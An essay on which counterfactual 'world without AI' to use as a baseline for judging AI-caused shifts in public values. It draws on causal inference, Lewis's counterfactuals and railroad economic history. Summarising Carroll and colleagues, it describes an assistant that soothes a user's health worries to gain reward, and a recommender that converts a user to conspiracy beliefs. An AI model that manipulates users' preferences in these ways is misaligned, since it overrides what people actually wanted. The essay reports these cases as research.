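# Which World Without AI? Choosing the Baseline for Judging Changes in Public Values

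## Why judging value change needs a comparison world

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act according to what people want or value. When a system serves millions of people instead of one, it needs defaults that suit people who disagree. Some developers look for those defaults in public values, meaning what a population considers important or right, as its members show in surveys, votes, deliberation and conduct.

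Public values change for many reasons, even while developers are consulting them, and AI is now one of those reasons. People who talk to chatbots, learn from automated tutors and read feeds ranked by an algorithm may come to care about different things than they otherwise would have. Judging such a change requires knowing how much of it is due to AI, which means comparing actual public values with those of a world in which AI is absent or different. There are many such worlds, including one in which AI was never invented and one in which it came later, and a change that seems due to AI when compared with one of them may not when compared with another.

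### Public values as a moving target

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec to describe how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tested the Spec against public opinion. Researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each person 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four candidate replies to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

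In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is also asking the public where it disagrees with the balance the new version strikes. The Spec doesn't simply record public opinion, because OpenAI writes it and sets the limits within which developers and users direct the models, but the company does check its work against public values, among other things.

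A survey of this kind records what people value on the day they answer. OpenAI conceded that its methods do not yet capture how principles change over time, and this gap matters more once the models themselves help change them. Suppose that millions of people get used to a chatbot that stays carefully neutral on political questions, and come to think that neutrality is the right way to handle them. A later survey would find closer agreement between the public and the Spec, even though the developer had moved no closer to anything people valued independently of its product.

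The same loop can form around a single person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it gets more reward by soothing her worries about health than by continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. The assistant has served her well if we judge by her later preferences, but has manipulated her if we judge by her earlier ones.

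AI can also become part of how a public expresses its values. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested AI representatives that deliberate about policy on behalf of individuals, with 746 people taking part. The agents reliably moved policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence on the result. Such agents could change a public's recorded verdict without changing what any of its members care about, so a shift in the record alone is weak evidence of a shift in values.

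### Counterfactual, antecedent, baseline

Comparing public values before and after AI spread is not enough to show AI's effect, because values also change for other reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews survey research that links differences between generations to economic security and stable institutions, and psychological work on how people reorder their priorities as they age. A before-and-after comparison would count all of these changes as effects of AI. It would also miss any change that AI prevented, because the value would be the same at both dates.

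Answering the question requires a counterfactual, a statement about what would have been the case if something had been different, such as "If AI had never existed, fewer people would think this." The "if" part, called the antecedent, specifies how AI is absent or altered, and so picks out an imagined world, the baseline, to compare with the actual one. AI-caused value change is the difference between actual public values and public values in the baseline, normally at the same date.

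In a hypothetical country, 70 per cent of adults believe that grown children should look after ageing parents at home. Ten years later, after care robots and companion chatbots have spread, 50 per cent believe it. Smaller families and longer working lives would have brought the figure down to 55 per cent even if AI had never existed, so against that baseline AI accounts for 5 of the 20 points. Another possible baseline is a world in which developers built systems that coach relatives in caring for their parents instead of systems that do the caring. If 65 per cent would have kept the belief in that world, AI as actually deployed accounts for 15 points. Both calculations are correct for the same history, but the first measures the effect of having AI at all, while the second measures the effect of building one kind of AI instead of another.

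Nobody can poll the people of an imagined world, so every baseline figure is an estimate, and some baselines are far easier to estimate than others. But there is nothing to estimate until someone has stated how the imagined world differs from ours.

### A formal version

Carroll and colleagues write that to say an AI system influenced a person, one must answer the question "relative to what?" They answer it with a mathematical model.

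The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function vary with θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. Each action can now change both the world and θ, and through θ, how steps are scored.

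A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The model assumes that one available policy, the inaction policy, always does nothing. Run it for a fixed number of steps and θ passes through some sequence of values. Chance plays a part, so the model gives a probability for each possible sequence. Carroll and colleagues call this set of probabilities the natural reward evolution: it describes how the person's evaluations would develop if the system did nothing. A policy π influences the person if it yields different probabilities:

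P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Their running example has a user called Bob and a system with two options. It can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his original state or returns him to it. Bob originally wants the system never to show him such content, even if he later becomes a believer, but as a believer he wants it always to do so. No policy is best by both standards. The natural evolution is easy to identify here, because Bob stays as he was if the system does nothing. Any policy that turns him into a believer therefore influences him.

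The example also shows how a system might learn such a policy without anyone intending it. Suppose training rewards the system for Bob's evaluations at each moment, roughly as a recommender system is rewarded for clicks. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure, because the original Bob hates it, and gains 100 points for each later one, because Bob now believes. Over three or more steps, converting him is the best strategy.

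The definition has no threshold, so even the slightest change in the probabilities counts as influence. A person can also be influenced without their views ever changing. Suppose Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist but would drift back to his old self if left alone. If the system's goal is to satisfy the preferences he had at the start, its best policy is to keep feeding him conspiracy material. Comparing Bob before and after would then show no change, even though the system had influenced him. The same could be true of a society whose opinions look stable because AI systems keep returning to people the views they already have.

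### From one assistant to a whole society

The inaction policy stops one system from acting on one person, but it leaves all other AI in place. If Bob's assistant does nothing, Bob still has colleagues who consult chatbots and reads articles that a language model helped to write. His "natural evolution" in the model may therefore already include a good deal of AI influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to a group, with θ standing for the group's aggregated preferences, but they leave that work to others. The extension would solve only part of the problem, because one would still have to specify which systems are inactive, from what date, and what people do instead of using them.

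Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that even for a single system, it is hard to say in practice what counts as inaction. Doing nothing has a clear meaning when the only alternative is to show Bob a conspiracy video. For a social media feed, it could mean an empty page, posts in chronological order or posts in random order, and each would influence readers differently. The researchers defend the inaction policy as an aid to theoretical analysis, and add that developers should be all the more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

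Kanwal and Tran loosen the assumption. They compare the system's policy π with a reference policy π₀, which need not be inaction, and they measure how far apart the two leave the person's preferences at each time t:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. A developer can then cap both the shift at each step and the total shift over time. They say the right reference policy depends on cultural and developmental context. It may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A pupil who comes to love geometry with an AI tutor has changed a great deal compared with a pupil who had no teaching, but perhaps hardly at all compared with one who had a good human teacher.

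Kanwal and Tran's measure can miss a growing split in a population because it compares expected values. If preferences lie on a numerical scale and a system pushes half of the population towards each extreme, the average can stay the same and the measure can be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions, so it would count the same shift as influence. That is a reason to compare full distributions when judging public values, where a growing split may matter more than a change in the average. On the choice of baseline, though, Kanwal and Tran's version is more useful, because it requires someone to choose the comparison world and defend that choice.

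### Caused by AI is not the same as bad

Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's story can seem desirable if we change the details but keep the mathematics the same. Suppose the system shows Bob difficult music instead of conspiracy theories. He dislikes it at first, but after some exposure he would not want to be without it. We can determine whether the system caused this change by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. Whether the change is bad, or came about illegitimately, depends on other things, such as whether the system deceived him, how the new preference affects his life and whether he endorses it on reflection.

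Some AI systems are meant to influence people, so a departure from the baseline is not necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be beneficial influence. A match with the baseline is not necessarily good, either. Kanwal and Tran note that a no-intervention baseline falls short where people's existing preferences are harmful, as with discrimination, addiction or violence. If prejudice would have persisted without AI and persists with it, AI has caused no change, but the prejudice is still harmful.

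Carroll and colleagues propose a way to judge policies against the baseline. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction. This test avoids having to decide which version of Bob is right, but it is extremely cautious. In the conspiracy example only doing nothing passes, and they expect the same in many other domains. A developer who wants to do more has to judge which changes are acceptable, and cannot do that by comparison with inaction alone.

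So a baseline settles, at most, how much of a value change to attribute to AI. That still matters, because a public that dislikes how its values have changed can address the change by acting on AI only if AI helped cause it. Four comparison worlds are serious candidates for the baseline, though whether any of them is neutral is open to dispute. In the first, nobody ever invented AI. In the second, AI arrived ten years later, in a society that other forces had continued to change in the meantime. In the third, AI arrived when it actually did, but developers deployed different systems from the ones people use now. In the fourth, the actual systems exist, and people use them for everything except changing what others believe or value.

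## What the words "without AI" leave undecided

"If there had been no AI" can describe more than one situation, even though "AI never invented" seems the plainest of these four baselines. Anyone asking what the public would have valued in that case must first decide what disappears, from what date and by what means, what people have instead, and who goes without.

### Five choices behind one phrase

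"AI" can mean just chatbots built on large language models, or it can also include machine translation, face recognition and the algorithms that rank social media feeds. Theechoice of meaning matters if a researcher wants to know whether AI has made people more willing to be watched in public places. A world without chatbots would still have cameras that recognise faces, and people there may be just as willing to be watched. Their attitudes might be quite different if none of these systems existed and all cameras were ordinary ones.

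The date when AI is removed matters because values can outlast whatever produced them. If ranked feeds disappear in 2010, the young adults of 2026 grew up without them, but if feeds disappear in 2025, the same people had them throughout their teens. A comparison with the world that lost feeds in 2025 would miss any conviction that feeds had already produced and people kept, because people would hold it in both worlds.

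AI could be missing because chips never became cheap enough, because research went slowly, or because governments banned it. If governments banned it after a run of frightening accidents, the public would remember those accidents. People who lacked AI only because chips were too expensive would have no such memories and might look forward to having it.

In a world without AI, something else would also take its place. A man who spends an hour every evening with a companion chatbot might otherwise have spent it on the phone to his sister or watching television. Whether the chatbot has weakened his attachment to his family depends a good deal on which he would have done. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins make the same point about exercise in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). To define its effect, they argue, one must specify how people would otherwise use the time, such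 as rehearsing with a band or watching television. The substitutes are harder to list for a whole society, as the economic historian Robert Fogel found when he imagined the United States without railroads.

Finally, AI can be absent for one person, one country or everyone. A trial might keep chatbots from 1,000 volunteers for a year while their neighbours go on using them. The volunteers, like Bob with his idle assistant, would still live among people who use AI. The trial would measure how using a chatbot affects a person in a society where chatbots are common, and it could find no effect even if chatbots had changed the whole society. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) explain in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* that standard methods for estimating causal effects assume one person's outcome doesn't depend on another person's treatment. That assumption is a poor one here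 because values pass from person to person.

### The nearest world

In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, the American philosopher David Lewis gave a general account of which imagined world a counterfactual is about. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On Lewis's account, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C. "Without AI, fewer people would support this policy" is therefore true if support is lower in the most similar worlds that lack AI.

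The account needs a measure of similarity, and the obvious measure gives wrong answers. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world in which the signal fails on its way to the rockets looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied with a ranking. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that a different action requires either a different past or some breach of the laws, which he called a miracle. His priorities, from most to least important, are:

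1. to avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of the laws;
2. to maximise the stretch of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly;
3. to avoid even small, local breaches;
4. to secure approximate similarity afterwards, which counts for little or nothing.

On this ranking, the nearest world in which Nixon presses the button has exactly our history until shortly beforehand. Then a small miracle makes a few extra neurons fire in his brain, he presses the button, and events follow the ordinary laws from there. Stopping the signal would take another miracle, and would make later events only approximately like ours, since Nixon would still remember pressing the button and his fingerprints would still be on it. Erasing every trace would take a vast number of miracles. The resulting rule of thumb is to keep actual history for as long as possible, make a small change late, and then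 let events follow the ordinary laws.

The last item on the list matters for public values. A world without AI does not count as closer to ours just because its people end up thinking much as we do. If the departure leads to very different convictions within a few years, those convictions belong in the baseline.

Lewis's rule also excludes what he called back-tracking, which is reasoning from a supposed event to a change in its causes. In one example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. A back-tracking argument might conclude that Jack would help, because Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel. Lewis allowed that a conversation can make such reasoning appropriate for a while, but under the standard reading the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcomes his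 pride. A back-tracking argument about AI would be that our society was bound to build AI, so a society without it must have cared less about profit and convenience. Under the standard reading, the society without AI starts with the values ours had at the divergence point.

That reading works for Nixon because he would have pressed the button at a particular moment, but "If there had been no AI" doesn't specify one. Lewis noticed that a simple rule about dates cannot handle an antecedent like "If kangaroos had no tails", and AI raises a similar difficulty because it came out of many laboratories over decades. Removing it in 2022 would take miracles in thousands of buildings at once, which the first priority forbids. An earlier departure could be smaller, but it would lose years of matching history and might not prevent AI if other researchers then made the same discoveries. The priorities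 favour an earlier departure but don't determine the year. Lewis wrote that even with these priorities, "plenty of unresolved vagueness remains".

Lewis regarded some of this vagueness as a virtue. If Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Lewis thought either answer could be right, though not both together, depending on what the speaker keeps fixed. Similarly, an office without AI might answer its letters with typists or with the ordinary software of the 2020s.

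In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Adam Elga later argued that in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, the ranking fails to keep the past fixed while the future varies. This objection matters less for choosing a baseline than for Lewis's theory, because an analyst can stipulate what Lewis hoped to derive: the actual past up to a short transition, no more change than the antecedent needs, and the actual laws afterwards. The analyst still has to choose the date of the transition.

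### "Rather than what?"

Another line of work starts from causes instead of worlds. Jonathan Schaffer (2005) argued that causation links four things, although we usually speak as if it linked only a cause and an effect. In his view, one event *rather than* some alternative causes one outcome *rather than* another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes this view alongside two simpler ones, in which only the effect or only the cause has an alternative. Schaffer recommended the four-part form to lawyers and judges, and Weber and De Bal's *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (2015) concludes that it is useful in those sciences too.

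On this view, "AI caused it" is incomplete in the way that "Leeds is north of" is incomplete. The claim also needs to specify the alternative to AI and the alternative outcome. In the earlier example of care for ageing parents, the existence of AI, rather than its absence, caused support to be 50 rather than 55 per cent. It did not cause support to be 50 rather than the original 70 per cent, although a headline might well attribute the whole fall to AI.

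Changing the alternative can reverse the direction of an effect. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland gives an example in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*: smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. He argues that speaking of the effect of a pack a day is meaningless without at least implying a baseline. A news chatbot might likewise leave its users more tolerant of their opponents than a feed full of angry posts would, but less tolerant than a good local newspaper would. Two researchers using different baselines could therefore correctly report opposite effects of the same chatbot.

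### Why a vague intervention has no single effect

Naming "no AI" as the alternative is only a start, because the phrase may itself describe several alternatives. Epidemiologists face this problem when they study conditions such as obesity. In an example from Hernán and Robins's *Causal Inference*, a man called Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight because he exercises less, he dies of a heart attack at 49. If he gains it because he eats more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. Hernán and Robins conclude that the question of what would happen to Zeus if he gained 20 kilograms is too vague to have an answer, because weight can only be changed by some means, and the means may itself affect the heart. Asking about the effect of taking a weight-loss pill avoids this problem because the question specifies the means.

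Hernán's *Does water kill?* (2016) applies the same test to the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to drinking water. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, follows Hernán's title question through successive revisions, each of which removes a way two people could mean different things by it. "Water" becomes fresh water, then a swig of fresh water, then a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September. The next version adds a comparison with people who drink only from other pumps, and the last adds that nobody treats the drinker for dehydration if diarrhoea starts.

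The question about AI could be fixed in a similar way. This version is clumsy but settles all five choices: "Did support for this policy among the country's adults rise by 2026 because people everywhere could use chatbots from late 2022, compared with a world in which a shortage of chips kept chatbots off the market and people relied on ordinary search engines?"

VanderWeele and Hernán supply a notation for treatments that come in several versions. They write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome under treatment a by means k. If the treatment is surgery, k might be the surgeon. The version makes no difference when

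Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every pair of versions k and k′,

and only then can one drop k and speak simply of the outcome under a. They add that this condition may hold for one outcome and fail for another. *Causal Inference* has a good illustration: how a person became obese may matter greatly for heart disease, and not at all for whether an employer who sees a photograph invites that person to an interview. The same caution applies to AI. The reason for its absence may hardly affect how many people enjoy doing crosswords, but it could have a large effect on how far they trust the government, especially if the government had banned it.

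### One public, three worlds without AI

Suppose half the adults in a country now support letting employers monitor their staff electronically. Support differs across three imagined versions of the country, each of which lacks AI for a different reason.

| Why AI is missing | Support without AI | Actual support | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| A public revolt led to a ban | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
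| Research was slow | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

AI raised support by 10, 20 or 5 points, depending on the reason for its absence. These effects can be averaged into one figure, but changing the weights can move that figure anywhere from 5 to 20 points without adding any information about the country. If each world counts equally, the average is (10 + 20 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 11.7 points. If slow research gets 80 per cent of the weight and the other two worlds get 10 per cent each, it is 7 points. If the revolt gets the 80 per cent instead, it is 17.5 points.

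Averages of this kind make sense in medicine, where the weights can come from real frequencies. VanderWeele and Hernán imagine a patient who must decide whether to have an operation but cannot choose the surgeon. This patient needs to know the average result across the surgeons who actually perform it. Even in medicine, an average from one population may not hold in another. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) shows that the effect of a treatment with many versions, such as "prevention of obesity", depends on how common each version is in the population, and can be unpredictable when the versions are unknown. Nobody can count how often societies end up without AI because of revolts or chip shortages, so the weights would have to express someone's judgement of how AI would most likely have failed to appear. Two well-informed people could reasonably disagree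 about that.

The revolt is also a poor baseline because a public that rises up against AI already differs from ours. It may care more about privacy or distrust large companies, and those attitudes would lower support for workplace monitoring whether or not the revolt succeeded. Suppose the same revolt had happened, the government had refused to ban AI, and support had been 35 per cent. Then 15 points of the 20-point gap would reflect the revolt and the attitudes behind it, and only 5 would reflect the absence of AI. Lewis's rule also counts against this world, since a revolt large enough to end AI would require many people to think differently well before the ban.

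Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal diagrams, would draw a different lesson. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, he defends the view that causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes, and that manipulation is only a convenient way to investigate them. Lundberg applies this view to another of Hernán's examples, in which the risk of death at a given weight depends on whether smoking or moderate exercise produced that weight. One could treat smoking and exercise as confounding variables and show them separately from weight in the diagram. In the same way, a researcher could enter the revolt in the diagram as a cause of both the ban and the low support, and then estimate the effect of AI with the revolt held fixed. This is how the 15 points and the 5 were separated above. But the researcher can do this only after listing the revolt, the chip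 shortage and everything else that might have both kept AI away and shaped opinion, so Pearl's method requires much of the same detail.

The full 20 points are still the right figure for a campaigner deciding whether to start such a revolt. The campaigner would want to know its whole effect on public opinion, including the part that had nothing to do with the ban.

### How much one imagined history has to stipulate

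Even a much smaller change than removing AI requires many further assumptions. An online essay imagines a history in which nobody took the idea of human-level AI seriously outside science fiction. In this history, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, never spoke to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the people who in reality went on to lead DeepMind and OpenAI. Those companies and Anthropic don't exist, but the technology still arrives, though quietly.

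The essay needs dozens of other assumptions to get from that opening to the late 2020s. Image recognition breaks through much as it did in our world, but companies are slower to buy the hardware to exploit it. Language models first appear in 2021 as an obscure service from cloud providers, who consider them clever parrots and see little reason to train them on human preferences. Hobbyists discover the benefits of training on far more data, and large firms copy them. European competition regulators and supply problems push ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, to license its technology to other companies, which later removes a bottleneck in chip production. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, but with far less preparation.

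Hardly any of this follows from the absence of Yudkowsky's conversations. The ASML licences especially look like a second departure from real history, and one reader remarked that the timeline might need more than one divergence point. Another reader thought a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would be much more like ours, and perhaps six months to a year behind it, because philosophy courses, films and the chess computer Deep Blue had already made thinking machines familiar. The author replied that people too readily treat technology as predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which the author said languished for a couple of decades for lack of excitement and investment.

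The two sides started from the same hypothetical change but pictured very different worlds. They disagreed about whether a few founders can redirect a technology or whether someone else would soon have done much the same. Evidence could narrow that disagreement, but the words "if Yudkowsky had never met them" could not. The author conceded that the timeline is a story and not evidence of what would have happened. It is useful here as a partial list of what anyone has to assume, but it includes almost nothing about what people in that world value, which would require another set of assumptions.

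### Do people really need this much precision?

Requiring five separate choices may look pedantic, since people regularly use counterfactuals without specifying any of them. "If I hadn't had my phone, I'd have got lost" is clear as it stands. Listeners don't wonder whether the speaker means a world in which nobody invented telephones, or ask what the speaker would have carried instead.

They manage because everyone in the conversation knows that the speaker means this phone, on this trip, left at home by accident. Lewis also observed that when someone says something that is true only under an unusual reading, cooperative listeners switch to that reading to give the speaker a chance of being right. Shared context and cooperation help much less in a public argument about whether AI has changed a nation's values. A developer may have in mind last year's model as the alternative, while a legislator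 may be thinking of a ban and a historian of a century without computers that learn. They have no shared purpose that would select one of these, and people arguing over blame have little reason to interpret one another generously. They may disagree about "the effect of AI" for a long time before they notice that they are discussing different effects.

Some epidemiologists think the demand for precision has gone too far even in their own field. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce complain that it would limit epidemiologists to studying interventions and prevent them from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes. They point out that nobody could attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without naming some way of preventing obesity. VanderWeele (2018) is more permissive than the position they criticize. He requires a hypothetical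 intervention only to specify a state of affairs that, together with the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, determines one outcome, or one set of probabilities, for each person.

The critics are right that a loose claim can be true and useful. In the workplace monitoring example, support is lower in all three worlds without AI, so "AI raised support" is true whichever one a speaker means, and so is "AI raised support by 5 to 20 points". Looseness becomes a problem when the direction of the effect depends on which world is meant, or when someone wants to use a single figure to decide how much to do about the effect.

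Complete precision is impossible in any case. Hernán and Robins note that a study of running need not record whether people circle the park clockwise, because experts agree that it makes no difference. They ask only for enough detail that "no meaningful vagueness remains", and they accept that later research may show that the experts left out something important. For example, a chip shortage caused by a factory fire and one caused by a trade war may seem interchangeable as reasons for a world without AI. But a trade war could itself change how warmly people feel towards foreigners, so the cause of the shortage matters if that is the value being studied.

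## First baseline: AI was never invented

In the first baseline, nobody ever invents AI. History runs as it did up to the divergence point, and afterwards people use whatever else they can devise. The date of the divergence depends on what "AI" means.

### Three possible dates

Historians usually date the field of AI to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The workshop's organisers had introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in their funding proposal. Another natural date is 2012, when a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The win drew researchers and companies to deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large collections of examples. A third is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbots became a mass product.

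| Divergence point | Search ranking | Recommendation feeds | Machine translation | Public chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Only if ranking pages by their links is not AI | Only lists that editors choose or that run in date order | None, or crude programs | None |
| 2012 | Yes, by older methods | Yes, by older methods | Yes, but often clumsy | None like ChatGPT |
| 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and mostly fluent | None like ChatGPT |

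The 1956 world is the hardest to describe. Researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian sentences in 1954, so a world that diverges from ours at Dartmouth would still include the first attempts at AI. Google's original search engine, from 1998, relied heavily on the links between pages, a method that some people might call AI and others ordinary mathematics. Whoever defines the baseline has to decide whether people in it can use Google, which may affect much of what they know and believe.

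In a society that diverges in 2012, Facebook has already been ranking posts and Netflix recommending films for some years, and engineers would presumably keep improving the older methods. A society that diverges in 2022 hardly fits the phrase "never invented", because programmers had been able to use GPT-3, one of ChatGPT's predecessors, since 2020, and deep learning had been shaping feeds for years. The phrase is accurate for that society only if "AI" means a capable chatbot that anyone can use.

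Suppose half the adults in a country think every child should learn a foreign language. The figure would be 52 per cent in the 2022 world, 58 per cent in the 2012 world and 65 per cent in the 1956 world. AI has therefore lowered support by 2, 8 or 15 points, depending on the date chosen. The 2022 date gives the smallest effect because it leaves out people whose minds translation apps had already changed. The 1956 date includes them, but estimating the 65 per cent requires working out seventy years of imagined history.

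### The United States without railroads

Economic historians have studied how history might have gone without a particular technology, and their best-studied case is the American railroad. By 1960 many of them thought the country could hardly have grown without it. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that the evidence supported only a much weaker claim. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, and by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. But if trains did the same job as boats and were only slightly cheaper, shippers would still have switched, and the country would have gained little. For the same reason, heavy use of AI is weak evidence that it has a large effect.

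Fogel proposed to measure the gain by what he called the social saving. This is the difference between what it actually cost to ship a year's goods and what it would have cost to ship exactly the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the general formula, which in slightly different notation is:

social saving = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁

P₁ is the price with the innovation, P₀ the price without it, and Q₁ the quantity people buy once they have it. If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

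Fogel began with farm produce sent from the big Midwestern markets, such as Chicago and St Louis, to about ninety cities in the East and South. Leunig reports that if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving in 1890 would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals as the alternative, it was about 1 per cent.

In his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel added the shorter journeys that began on farms. Many of these farms were so far from water that carting a crop to a canal could cost several times what the crop was worth. But a railroad's yearly benefit to a farm cannot exceed the value of the farm's crops, so Fogel assumed that farmers without railroads would have abandoned some land. He also used topographical maps to identify 37 new canals, 5,000 miles in all, that would have been worth digging, and assumed that people would have improved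 more of the roads. With these adjustments, his estimate for the shorter journeys fell as low as 0.8 per cent of gross national product (GNP). Without them, and with a rough allowance for all other freight, the national total was at most 4.7 per cent.

Fogel considered such totals too high, because they are calculated as if people would ship the same goods along the same routes whatever the price. Critics thought he had left out gains. Leunig describes the economic historian Paul David's objection that cheap transport can let other industries grow and so lower their own costs. Leunig's example is the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. A business like that needed fast, reliable deliveries across the country, which canals could not offer.

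### Why later estimates are larger

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, started from the value of farmland. They mapped the cheapest freight routes between American counties and used them to calculate each county's "market access". In the approximation that Hornbeck (2025) presents in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, the market access of county c is

MA_c ≈ Σ τ_cd^(−θ) × L_d, summed over all other counties d.

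Here L_d is the population of county d, τ_cd is the cost of trading with it, and θ sets how steeply trade falls as that cost rises. A large city adds more to a county's access when the route to it is cheap. A new railroad line hundreds of miles away can therefore make a county's land more valuable. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, and that extra canals or better country roads could have made up little of the loss.

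That is still a modest effect, about 3.2 per cent of GNP a year. The much larger figures come from *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024), which drops an assumption that the earlier studies shared. Fogel's method assumes that the rest of the economy is efficient, so an extra dollar spent on labour or materials produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods. Using census data on manufacturing, Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that firms typically used too few inputs, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or were keeping prices high. An extra dollar of inputs produced goods worth roughly $1.20 to $1.33. Railroads encouraged these firms to expand, and each expansion added more value than it cost. That gain does not appear in the freight bill, so the social saving is no longer an upper limit on what the country would have lost without railroads.

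The size of the loss also depends on who is assumed to live in the country without railroads. With the same total population as in 1890, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity falls by 5.5 per cent. Adding the 2.7 per cent they take from Fogel for higher transport costs gives a total loss about three times his estimate. But many people had immigrated to a country that already had railroads, and fewer might have come to a poorer one. If the population shrinks until the remaining workers are as well off as before, it ends up 66 per cent smaller and the loss is 26.7 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the actual loss would fall between these extremes. For instance, removing only immigrants and the white American-born children of immigrants gives a loss of 14 per cent.

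| Imagined United States in 1890 | Estimated loss | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance farm trade goes by wagon | Over a third of national income | Leunig, from Fogel |
| Long-distance farm trade goes by water | About 1% of national income | Leunig, from Fogel |
| All freight uses the old alternatives, with no adjustments | Up to 4.7% of GNP | Leunig, from Fogel |
| No railroads, same population | 5.5%, plus dearer transport | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |
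| No railroads, smaller population | 26.7% | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |
| No railroads, smaller population, Fogel's extra canals | 23.5% | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |
| Railroads at double the price | 8.7% | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, but they show how much the result depends on which substitutes are assumed. Substituting wagons for canals raises Fogel's estimate for long-distance farm trade more than thirtyfold. Researchers who allow the same substitutes can still disagree about how much they would have helped. Fogel's 5,000 miles of canals would bring a good deal of farmland back within reach of a market, yet in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model they offset only 12 per cent of the loss.

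The same choice arises with AI. If the imagined world has cheap human translators, well-staffed libraries and good conventional software, its people may live much as we do and want much the same things. If it has our volume of online text and no good way of sorting it, their lives and wants may be less like ours. Fogel could hold the goods fixed and ask what they would have cost to move, but anyone studying values has to ask whether people would still have wanted the goods. The cost of replacing every chatbot conversation with a human adviser would show how expensive the substitute is, but not whether people without chatbots would have wanted so much advice.

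### Could there have been a world without AI?

The social theorist Jon Elster raised a more basic objection to Fogel's project in *Logic and Society* (1978). Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, summarises it, and one can set it out in steps:

1. To measure what railroads did for the economy, one must work out how the economy would have developed without them.
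2. That depends on what people would have invented instead. Engineers might, for example, have built the internal combustion engine earlier.
3. Only a theory of technical change, which explains why inventions appear when they do, can say whether they would have.
4. A theory good enough to do that would also show that railroads had to appear when they did.
5. So the theory one needs to describe a world without railroads rules that world out.

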